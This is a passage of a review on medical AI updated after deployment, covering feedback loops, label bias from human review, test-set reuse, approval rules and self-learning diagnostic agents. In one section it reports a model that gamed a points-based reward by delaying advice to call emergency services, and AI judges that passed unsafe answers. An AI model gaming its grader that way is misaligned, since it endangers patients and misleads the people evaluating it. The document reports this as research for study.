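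Adam and colleagues simulated this process with about 31,000 records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital stays in Boston. They trained neural networks to predict death within 48 hours, updated them on each year's records and tested them on the next year's. In the main experiments, they recorded every false alarm as a death, a worst case they equate with fully autonomous decisions. They warn that such a model can get worse while its accuracy against the recorded labels appears stable or even improves.

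False alarms made the retrained models worse. When the researchers chose the alert threshold to maximise the F1 score, a common measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, the model wrongly flagged 19% of the patients who would have survived. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% gave better predictions on average after 2002, although its initial F1 score was lower. More complex networks deteriorated more when false alarms were common, which fits the researchers' explanation that such networks can learn the false labels more closely. Shadow deployment can't detect error amplification because clinicians don't see the predictions, so the predictions don't affect outcomes.

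Even a locked model can make its predictions come true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital ends up treating patients who won't benefit instead of those who would.

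An invented example shows why nobody would notice. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When all of them received radiotherapy, 60 with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones survived six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of those with fast tumours survive. How well a model ranks patients is usually measured by the *AUC*, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome a higher score than one who doesn't. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Here 20 more patients die, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

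The researchers proved that this can happen in a simple setting, with one treatment, one yes-or-no feature of the patient, and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, a change in AUC means opposite things depending on what the hospital did before:

| Whom the model selects for treatment | Whom the hospital treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
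|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the bottom row, so its rising AUC is a sign of harm. If patients received no early treatment before the sepsis alert was introduced, the alert belongs in the top row and its falling accuracy is a sign of benefit. In a numerical experiment limited to treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. They did not need to assume extreme treatment effects.

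Their other theorem concerns *calibration*, which means that predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then the hospital either treats patients as it did before or changed treatment only for patients on whom treatment has no effect. Staying perfectly calibrated is therefore a sign that a model meant to guide treatment has not changed patients' outcomes.

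Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and the researchers leave more complicated policies to future work. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that good accuracy after launch proves a model safe. The researchers say guidance from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency seems to focus on monitoring predictive performance, which would miss this kind of harm. The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to reduce feedback loops if the systems keep learning, but a locked model would still have harmed the radiotherapy patients.

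### How reviewers change the record

Human reviewers can keep a model's errors out of the records, but only the errors they notice. Suppose a model is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 cases, and reviewers catch 40% of the errors without ever overruling a right answer. They correct 400 errors and approve the other 600. Measuring accuracy by how often reviewers agreed with the model would give 96%, when the true figure is 90%.

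Measured accuracy also rises as supervision gets worse. If automation bias sets in and reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, the model appears to be 98% accurate. A hospital that relaxed its supervision in response to that number would be doing so because its reviewers had missed errors.

These labels can block an improvement as well as preserve a mistake. The 600 errors that reviewers approved are now recorded as correct answers. If the developer tested a flawless new version on the 10,000 recorded cases, it would disagree with all 600 and score 94%, below the old version's 96%. Testing whether an update is better therefore requires labels from experts who have not seen the old model's answers. This takes experts' time, but unlike withholding an alert, it doesn't have to deprive anyone of treatment.

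Reviewers still help, and some of Adam and colleagues' simulations suggest how much. They compared two models. One wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, and half of those errors, chosen at random, were corrected. The other wrongly flagged 10%, and none were corrected. Both put about the same number of false labels into the first update, but the corrected model deteriorated considerably less. The researchers explain that random correction removes errors of every kind, whereas a stricter threshold removes only the borderline ones.

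Real reviewers are unlikely to correct errors at random. They will probably catch absurd errors but miss plausible ones, especially where the model repeats an assumption they share. The simulation therefore probably overstates how well human review works.

Information is also lost when a reviewer overrules the model. If an AI recommends sending a patient home and the doctor admits them instead, nobody finds out whether the patient would have been safe at home. The hospital can treat the doctor's decision as the right answer, but that assumes the doctor was right. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) tests a method that fills in some of the missing outcomes with experts' decisions where the experts are consistent and confident. This can greatly improve predictions for patients whose outcomes are missing while barely changing the results for patients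 whose outcomes are known. However, experts may agree because they share a misconception, a problem the paper leaves for later work.

Such misconceptions can sustain themselves without any AI. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how doctors' beliefs about who gets a disease affect whom they diagnose. If they think a disease is rare in some group, they may diagnose it less often there, and the records will seem to confirm the belief. A model trained on those records would reproduce the error, and reviewers who share the belief would approve it.

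Data from an AI acting alone would still be skewed, because the hospital would see the results of the AI's choices but no longer see what happens when a doctor chooses differently. Whether or not the AI acts alone, someone has to collect the missing comparison data before the AI can safely learn from the results.

Clinicians' trust can also affect how soon anyone notices that a model is failing. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated clinicians who ignored a model's score, clinicians who treated patients in proportion to it, and clinicians who treated nearly everyone above a 50% risk and nearly no one below. In a simulation where the model's errors grew mainly among high-risk patients, stronger trust delayed the alarm substantially because the monitored data then came mostly from patients whose risk had shifted less. When the errors were spread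 differently, stronger trust made little difference or brought the alarm forward.

### Simulations on hospital records

In the largest simulation, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) examined what retraining does when a model succeeds in preventing the outcomes it predicts. They took records of 130,000 critical care admissions at two hospital groups, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and altered the outcomes as a deployed model might have done. No patient received care based on these models. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the final version of the paper, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, in October 2023.

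To test retraining, they divided the Boston records into ten periods of equal length. They trained a model to predict death after admission to intensive care and simulated its use in the next period by changing some correctly predicted deaths to survivals. Then they retrained it on the altered records and repeated the process. The share of correctly predicted deaths changed to survivals ranged from 5% to 75%.

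At 5%, one round of retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, *specificity*, the share of survivors the model correctly left unflagged, fell from 44% to 27%. Performance levelled off after another round or so. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 60% when the model had no effect, 48% when it prevented 5% of the deaths it predicted, and 41% when it prevented half of them.

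The drop is surprisingly large for so few altered records, and prevented deaths may not explain all of it. In the simulation, staff also neglected 1% of the patients whom the model correctly classified as safe, and those patients were recorded as dying. If 10% of patients die, a 5% success rate removes four or five deaths per 1,000 patients from the labels used for retraining, and neglect adds about four. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in the published version the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

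Vaid and colleagues also tested whether using one model can distort the data used to train another. They simulated the use of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a condition that can lead to death, and then trained a separate model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to a kidney injury. When acting on the kidney model's predictions prevented half of the predicted injuries, 185 of those deaths no longer occurred in the data. The new model's specificity was 54% instead of 63%, though its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. Using a model can therefore distort the training data for a hospital's next one, even if the hospital keeps every model locked.

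In another test, two models ran at the same time, and acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition enough to make the other model's prediction out of date. According to ACP Internist, each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, the researchers recommend basing each prediction on fresh data, though they admit that this can be costly or impractical.

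The study tested two repairs to the training data: marking the patients whom staff had treated because of a prediction, and leaving those patients out. Neither restored the lost specificity in the retraining test. In the test where the kidney model had already been in use, neither noticeably helped the model that predicted death when rates of prevention were high.

Retraining can still be the right decision, because a developer who refuses to retrain for fear of feedback gives up possible improvements in performance. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that uses emergency triage data to predict which patients a hospital will admit. Over six simulated years, from 2018 to 2023, the original model had an average AUC of 0.875, while one retrained every six months reached 0.893. Retraining every three months gave no further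 gain. The study covered drift, including during the pandemic years, but did not test a model that changes the outcomes it predicts.

### How often it happens in hospitals

A simulation can show that a feedback loop is possible and how its size depends on the assumptions, but not how often clinicians act on a prediction, how often their action changes the outcome, or how many developers retrain on the resulting records without correction. Many clinical models are never retrained after deployment, so these feedback loops may be uncommon today.

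The best evidence so far on how strong the effect would be comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which has used CHARTwatch, a model that predicts deterioration on its medical wards, since October 2020. To decide whether to retrain it, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, 2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts after 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had already expected the deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30 and disagreed in 34. The researchers then used these observations to choose realistic settings for a simulation of retraining.

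In the setting closest to CHARTwatch, about 10% of correct alerts prevented the outcome. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger drop even with half that rate of prevention. The clinicians' answers may partly explain why real effects are small, since staff are unlikely to act differently when an alert matches what they already expect. But the finding comes from a conference poster about one hospital, and the retraining was simulated. An alert that prevented more deteriorations would also contaminate its records faster.

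Colacci and colleagues suggest leaving out flagged patients who did not have the outcome, since the alert might have saved them. This may reduce the bias, but in the sepsis example it would remove the 138 flagged patients who stayed well and leave only the 32 who deteriorated. The recorded risk would then rise from 19% to 100%, when the true figure is 47%. The new model might still rank patients correctly, so it could have a good AUC despite badly overstating their risk.

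Work from 2026 has added little evidence on how often this feedback occurs. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, argues that clinicians' reactions to a model may worsen its calibration over time. In his simulation, a model's AUC stays near 0.83 for a year while its average calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.12, but that rise comes from a change in how common the outcome is, not from feedback. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) are concerned that updates meant to fix an outdated model can introduce new risks, and they evaluate a framework for monitoring them.

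To measure the effect directly, hospitals would have to record which predictions staff saw, which they acted on and what they did. Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking these patients promptly. This information is hard to reconstruct later because a patient saved by an alert looks the same in the records as one who was never in danger.

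## Laboratory tests of updated and self-improving systems

Before using a retrained model on patients, a developer can run the old and new versions on recorded cases with known answers. This costs little and harms nobody, but the comparison can mislead if the test cases change along with the model, if the developer reuses the same cases too often, or if each version only has to match the one before it.

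### Telling a better model from an easier test

An updated model can score lower than the old version did and still be better, if its test images were harder. Suppose a chest X-ray model had an AUC of 0.80 on last year's test images, and the retrained version scores 0.78 on this year's. If the old version would have scored only 0.70 on this year's images, the update was a clear improvement.

*Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures that separate these effects. All five authors work at the FDA, though the paper does not represent the agency's policy. In the formulas, *S* is a model's score on a set of test data, using whatever metric suits the task.

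| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | *S*(new model, new data) − *S*(old model, new data) | How much the update improved the model on current patients |
| Potential | *S*(old model, old data) − *S*(old model, new data) | How much harder the new data are for the old model, and so how much it could win back by adapting |
| Retention | Weighted average of *S*(new model, earlier data) over all earlier test sets | How well the new model still handles earlier patients |

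In the example, learning is 0.08 and potential is 0.10. The change in the ordinary score always equals learning minus potential, hence the drop of 0.02. Retention is a weighted average over earlier test sets, with each set's weight proportional to exp(−0.5*t*), where *t* is 0 for the most recent earlier set, 1 for the one before, and so on. After four updates, the most recent earlier set counts for 46% of the average and the original set for 10%.

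Burgon and colleagues tested the measures on chest X-rays from two public collections, treating each combination of collection and X-ray technique as a separate population. They trained a neural network to detect disease and updated it four times while changing the mix of populations. Each step used 1,050 patients for training, 150 for tuning and 300 for testing, half of them with the disease. The team repeated every experiment 25 times.

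When one population gradually replaced another, learning stayed close to potential, and the score and retention were fairly stable. The team then repeated the sequence, freezing all but the last layer of the network after the initial training. Retention again stayed stable, but learning never reached potential and the score fell gradually.

In the last experiment, the data came from three populations in turn. The model scored highest after the second update, when potential was lowest, so the high score came more from an easier test than from a better model. After the third update, which introduced the third population, the score fell even though learning and retention both rose, so a developer who looked only at the scores might have rejected the better version.

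### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of parameters. Training adjusts those parameters to reduce errors on the current batch of cases. If the batch includes no patients of a kind the network learned about earlier, training can overwrite the parameter values it needs to recognise them. This causes the catastrophic forgetting that Lee and Lee warn about.

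An update can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some patients. Suppose a hospital group buys new scanners for most of its sites and retrains a model on images from the new machines. If accuracy rises by two percentage points for the 90% of patients scanned on the new machines and falls by ten points for the other 10%, overall accuracy still rises by 0.8 points.

Developers can reduce forgetting by keeping old cases in the training data. Each data set in the X-ray experiments shared patients with the previous one, which probably helped keep retention stable. Developers can also freeze part of the network, but the experiment with frozen layers showed that this limits how much the network can learn. Engineers call this the trade-off between *stability* and *plasticity*.

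Some forgetting is harmless, since a hospital that has scrapped its old scanners doesn't need a model that reads their images. But if the hospital still treats the original group of patients, the retention measure may understate the loss. With the weights above, retention would fall by only 0.03 if the AUC on those patients fell from 0.80 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The developer should check the score on each group of patients separately.

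### Reusing the same test cases

A developer could avoid the problem of changing data by using the same test set for every version, which also saves the cost of having experts label new cases. But each result reveals something about the cases in that set, so a developer who tries 50 changes and keeps the ones that pass will keep some that fit the test set's quirks but don't help other patients. If 50 worthless changes each had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass more than 99% of the time.

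*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulates a developer who deliberately exploits the test. The starting model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes were bad. The developer altered the weight of an irrelevant variable, learned only whether the change had passed a test on 100 cases, and pushed further in the same direction whenever it had. Without any correction for repeated testing, the procedure approved at least one inferior model in 75% of runs. By the end, it indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. Most developers would do less damage because they aren't trying to cheat, but the simulation shows that pass-or-fail results alone reveal enough information to make a small test set unreliable.

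The usual protection is to make each test stricter so that the total chance of a false approval stays at, say, 10%. The required strictness rises quickly with the number of tests, because the developer's next proposal can depend on every earlier result. A series of 15 pass-or-fail tests has 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible branches to guard against, and dividing the 10% equally among them leaves each test with a permitted error of about one in 330,000.

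Feng and colleagues found less strict methods that keep this protection. When an update passes, the methods make its share of the permitted error available to later tests. They also account for how similar successive versions are. The best method also requires the developer to write down an updating plan in advance. In a simulation where most updates were useful, it approved 5.5 of them on average, compared with two when the permitted error was divided equally among tests, and the final model had an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.75. On real intensive-care records, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, the methods ranked in the same order but the differences were smaller.

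Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that periodically replacing some of the test cases is not enough if developers still use the results to guide revisions. They recommend basing the release decision either on cases that played no part in choosing the new version or on a protocol, fixed in advance, that limits what developers learn from repeated tests.

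### Small losses that add up

A model can get steadily worse even if every update is tested on fresh cases. Approval rules usually have to allow some loss, since no test can prove that two versions are exactly equal. If each version may be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates can lower accuracy by ten points without breaking the rule. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*, which can arise when trials compare each new drug with the latest one rather than the best.

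Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several rules for approving updates. An update was acceptable if sensitivity (the share of sick patients a model identifies) or specificity rose and neither fell by more than five points. The rules differed in which earlier version the update had to be compared with.

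The table shows the sensitivity of the final model in three of the simulations. The last column gives the average sensitivity over the whole third simulation, in which the developer kept retraining the model on more data.

| Approval rule | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals improve and decline in turn | Retraining on more data | Average while retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
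| Approve everything | Model becomes useless | 71.1% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% | 84.5% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% | 84.0% |
| Compare with every approved version and cap the expected number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% | 82.5% |
| The same, but allow more risk after a proven improvement | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% | 82.5% |

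When each update was compared with the last approved version, sensitivity fell by about seven points over roughly nine updates. Comparing with the original version prevents that decline, but it allows later updates to lose much of what a model has gained. The two rules that compare each update with every approved version avoided both problems.

The stricter rules were also slower to let improvements through. When the developer retrained on more data, every rule that allowed updates ended with a model that caught more than 95% of sick patients. Over the whole period, however, the model would have caught 82.5% under the strictest rules and 92.2% if the developer had released every update. That gap is a simulated estimate of the harm from waiting that Emanuel complains about. Whether the stricter rules are worth the delay depends on how often the developer proposes bad updates, which a regulator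 can't know in advance.

All of this assumes that the patient population stays the same. When Feng and colleagues varied which of two models was better over time, one of the strict rules approved updates that looked good only when tested. By the end, sensitivity under that rule was 63%, compared with 77% for the original model, although the gap averaged only about two percentage points over the whole period. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) is about finding rules that still control errors when the population shifts.

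### Agents that learn from their cases

Most medical language-model agents that learn from use store notes on past cases. DxEvolve, the agent in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026), does this, and lessons from failed diagnoses were especially common among the cases where its answers improved. The agent in *EvoClinician* (2026) also rewrites the rules in its prompt, which it reads before each case, after a grader scores its last diagnosis. *Self-Evolving Agent Engineering for Healthcare* (2026), a review that has not been peer reviewed, describes a third approach, a training loop in which an agent records its work, automated checkers pick the best examples, and a developer's software fine-tunes the model on them.

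The idea became prominent in 2024 with Agent Hospital, a simulation in which language models played the doctors, nurses and patients. Its doctor agents treated thousands of virtual cases, according to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025). *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) explains that the agents learned without any change to the model's parameters. They kept a library of correct records and, after a mistake, worked out a general principle from the right answer. If the principle passed a check, they saved it and could consult it on later cases.

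*OpenHospital* (2026), one of several successors that year, put physician agents through 22 batches of cases in an artificial test arena. Their diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.1% to 57.3%, and the precision of the examinations they ordered from 45.1% to 61.3%. Their treatment plans improved much less, from 58.5% to 61.5% agreement with the reference. The gains could also mean that later cases were easier. Running the original agents on the last batch would show whether they were, and Burgon's measure of learning uses the same comparison.

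Zhang (2026) made such a comparison in *MedEvoEval*, using simulated patients. One language model played a doctor and another a patient, which could reveal only what was in a written case. The doctor had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. A third model, the manager, graded the result and wrote short rules for next time, such as what to do or avoid in a given situation. After 500 cases, Zhang tested the doctor on 200 new ones, with and without its memory.

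With memory, the doctor took 0.915 fewer turns per case, and its overall score rose by 0.0483. The score combines the quality of the answer with penalties for turns, tests and invalid requests:

*U* = 0.6 × quality − 0.2 × (turns/10) − 0.1 × (tests/3) − 0.1 × share of invalid tests

Using fewer turns accounts for 0.018 of the gain. If better answers account for all the rest, their quality rose by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the agent improved, but a good part of the improvement was speed. It also kept saving new rules during the 200 test cases, with the manager marking each one. A hospital would rarely get such prompt and complete feedback.

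A high score for a "self-learning" agent may not measure learning from use. The agent in *Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent* (2026) reached 92.46% accuracy on a set of diagnostic cases, but in that test it could not apply lessons from one case to the next.

*MedRSI* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) describes an agent that builds new tools instead of saving notes. The agent diagnoses a batch of recorded cases, checks its answers, groups its failures and then writes code or trains a small model to fix them. For example, if it misses several cases of glaucoma because the edge of the optic cup (a hollow in the optic nerve) is unclear, it might train a model to trace that edge. The agent continues to diagnose with its approved tools while the new tool runs on trial, and adds the new tool to them only if its benefit lasts across later groups of patients.

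The agent also gives priority to harmful errors. Each error has a weight of 1 + λ*c*, where *c* runs from 0 for a negligible consequence to 1 for a critical one. In Wu and colleagues' example, with λ set to 2, sending home a patient with advanced glaucoma gets a weight of 2.5, and calling an early case merely suspicious gets 1.5. This preference is fairly mild, since a critical error counts only three times as much as a negligible one.

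Wu and colleagues report that the agent outperformed agents with hand-built tools on public glaucoma and heart disease data and on two private tasks. The trial period is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't remove the problem of repeated testing. A useless tool will appear to help about half the time. If a tool only had to show some gain on four groups of patients in a row, one useless tool in 16 would pass, and an agent that tried 32 useless tools would adopt about two.

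### When another AI marks the answers

In Zhang's experiment, the manager both taught the doctor agent and marked its final test, so the doctor agent could raise its score by learning what the manager marked highly. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that an AI judge used to guide a change should never be the only evidence that the change worked.

There are good reasons to distrust AI judges. Across eight designs, they did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. In an evaluation of a paediatric system, AI judges asked for a simple pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In another study, researchers trained a model on a score that added up points for separate items of advice. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and made up the points with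 extra advice. Its answers scored lower for appropriateness than the untrained model's on physicians' criteria that had not been used in training.

Abou Mrad and colleagues want people who did not help develop the system to compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which. The developer would set the acceptance standard beforehand and commit to restoring the old version if the new one falls short in use.

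### Outcomes that a laboratory can't observe

A system that succeeds in simulated cases may not work in the clinic, as *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) points out. Zhang's simulated patients answered from a written record, whereas real patients forget symptoms or describe them badly. Nobody took the agents' recommended treatments, so the experiments could compare a plan with a reference answer but not show whether a patient would have recovered. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, accordingly describe self-improvement in clinical use as an aspiration rather than a solved problem.

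Some harms also take too long to appear. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for early cancer, whose makers were checking it against the diagnoses patients received over the following 30 months. A developer who released a new version every month would have released 30 before the first patients' follow-up was complete. Doctors would also investigate positive results more thoroughly, which would create another feedback loop because the test would influence the diagnoses used to judge it.

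Medical practice changes, but a stored set of cases reflects the tests, drugs and guidelines in use when it was compiled. This matters particularly for agents that rely on notes. In Zhang's experiment, the doctor agent had unlimited memory and never discarded a rule. If a guideline changed, such an agent could keep retrieving outdated advice, and a test on the old cases would mark it correct.

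## Controlled experiments on clinicians who supervise AI

As with Emanuel's hypothetical AI, review raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they add, that is, when *c*(1 − *a*) > *wa*. Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer changes to incorrect ones.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI's errors (*c*) and makes 5% of its correct outputs wrong (*w*). If the AI is right in 920 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 32 errors but adds 46, and accuracy falls from 92% to 90.6%. If the AI is right in 800 cases, the reviewer corrects 80 errors and adds 40, and accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. The reviewer lowers accuracy once the AI's own accuracy passes *c*/(*c* + *w*), which is about 89%. A hospital whose model improves from 80% to 92% should reconsider the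 reviewer, although the new model with review would still be more accurate than the old one.

Accuracy gives equal weight to trivial and fatal errors, so even the reviewer in the 92% example is worth having if the errors they correct are, on average, about one and a half times as harmful as the errors they add.

Most experiments report the accuracy of the AI alone and of the human and AI together, but not *c* or *w*, which makes the results hard to act on. A fall from 92% to 90.6% could also come from a reviewer who never corrects an error and changes 1.5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. That reviewer needs to check the answers more carefully, whereas the reviewer in the example needs to overrule the AI less often.

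### What 106 experiments found

The JAMA essay's claim that physicians worsen the performance of a superior AI relies heavily on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis reports effects in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

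| Which was better alone | Number of effect sizes | Both together, compared with the better of the two | Both together, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| AI | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| All experiments | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |

When the AI alone did better than people alone, people did much better with its help than without it, but not as well as the AI alone. When people alone did better than the AI alone, people working with the AI did better than either.

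One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows the pattern clearly, because the AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is still below the AI's own accuracy. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone, and the AI's help raised this to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits both results.

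The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues supports the essay's general claim, but it is much weaker evidence about doctors. Medical Economics reports that at least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine, so about four in five may not have been. The meta-analysis did not compare medicine with other fields. Its results varied greatly, and almost none of that variation was due to chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic. For 65 of the 370 effect sizes, researchers had simulated the AI.

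The experiments also tested a narrow kind of supervision. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. The essay extends its claim to humans on the loop, who would step in only occasionally, but the meta-analysis provides very little evidence about them. Only three experiments divided the work between human and AI in advance. In one of these, physical therapists gave an AI feedback about individual patients, and the AI then produced the assessment. The AI alone was more accurate than the therapists alone (87% versus 75%), but their feedback raised its accuracy to 93%.

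The comparison also has a small statistical bias against the combination. In each experiment, it is compared with the human or the AI, whichever scored higher, and part of that higher score may be luck.

Medical Economics also reports on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited in the essay, which found that physicians working with AI did not outperform the AI alone. This does not mean they made its results worse. If a reviewer leaves average accuracy unchanged, the hospital loses only the reviewer's time. Vaccaro and colleagues say that keeping people involved in radiology may be worthwhile even when the AI is more accurate on average, if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

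Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, but the same team found much the same pattern when it analysed 420 papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). In the earlier meta-analysis, the combination had seemed to be catching up with the better of the two, from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 in those from 2023. The newer result gives little reason to think that this trend continued.

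Only 171 of the update's 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the comparison that matters most for supervision has the least data. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. If an agent misread a study's design, the error could have affected the result without anyone noticing.

### Doctors alone, AI alone and both together

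The commentary *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists eight recent studies that compared AI with physicians on clinical reasoning. Only three tested physicians working with the AI. Goh and colleagues ran two, both randomised trials with GPT-4, and McDuff and colleagues ran the third with a Google model. The other five, including widely reported papers by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science* and by Ferber and colleagues in *Nature*, compared the AI only with physicians working without it.

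| Study and task | Physicians and cases | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024: diagnostic reasoning | 50 physicians, 6 written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, 2025: decisions on tests and treatment | 92 physicians, 5 written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff, 2025: correct diagnosis among ten suggestions | 20 physicians, 302 published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
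| Brodeur, 2026: decisions on tests and treatment | Physicians' scores from an earlier study, 5 written cases | 34% | Not tested | 89% |
| Brodeur, 2026: diagnosis at emergency triage | 2 physicians, 76 real cases | 55% and 50% | Not tested | 67% |
| Ferber, 2026: diagnosis in a simulated emergency department | 10 physicians, 311 cases | 78.1% | Not tested | 87.8% |

According to epocrates, the JAMA essay cites the first row, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone. The physicians could consult GPT-4 as they worked but weren't reviewing its answers, so a low score might mean that they asked it the wrong questions or didn't ask at all. If they had been reviewing its answers, they would have lost at least 17% of the points it had earned. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an editorial in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, notes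 that many participants in studies of this kind had never used an advanced generative AI before. The trial is good evidence that giving doctors a chatbot doesn't give them its abilities, but weaker evidence about what happens when a doctor checks a finished diagnosis.

In the second trial, physicians with GPT-4 did almost exactly as well as GPT-4 alone on decisions about tests and treatment. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, says this may mean that the doctors were unconsciously deferring to the AI. That is possible, but similar averages can't establish it, because doctors who corrected some answers and spoiled about as many others would get the same score. Both trials used the same model, but the first found a large loss from involving physicians and the second found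 almost none. The trials had only eleven cases between them, so the difference could come from the task or from the cases the researchers chose.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) was first released as a preprint, and *Science* published the final version in April 2026 without "superhuman" in the title. The study tested OpenAI's o1 models in six experiments, most of which reused cases and physicians' scores from earlier research. The model did extremely well in some experiments. In 20 teaching cases, 78 of its 80 answers earned a perfect score for how they set out the reasoning, compared with 28 of 80 from attending physicians.

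The model's advantage was less clear on a measure closer to safety. Its lists did not include significantly more of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss than the physicians' lists did. On six other diagnostic cases, the model scored 97% and the physicians 74%, but with so few cases this difference was not statistically significant either.

The most realistic experiment used the records of emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two attending physicians each suggested diagnoses from the written record, and two other physicians graded the suggestions without knowing their source. At triage, the model was right or very close in 51 of 76 cases, and the better of the two physicians was in 42. In the preprint, which had 79 cases, the model's lead over the better physician narrowed as information accumulated, from 11 percentage points at triage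 to four at admission.

Nobody used these suggestions to treat a patient. Brodeur and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and point out that emergency doctors are often more concerned with where a patient should go and what to do immediately than with the exact diagnosis. The model also worked only from text. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating, which may not be in the notes yet.

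Ferber and colleagues tested MIRA, the German agent that worked through recorded cases in a simulated hospital. The full set of 574 cases covered only eight diagnoses. MIRA diagnosed more accurately than the physicians and requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with their 38.3%. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) presents the agent as a "co-pilot" for physicians, who would keep ultimate responsibility. That may be sensible, but the experiment tested MIRA alone, so there is no evidence yet that a physician with MIRA would do better than either would separately. pharmaphorum's *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making* reports that MIRA's developers think it is too early to use the agent in real care.

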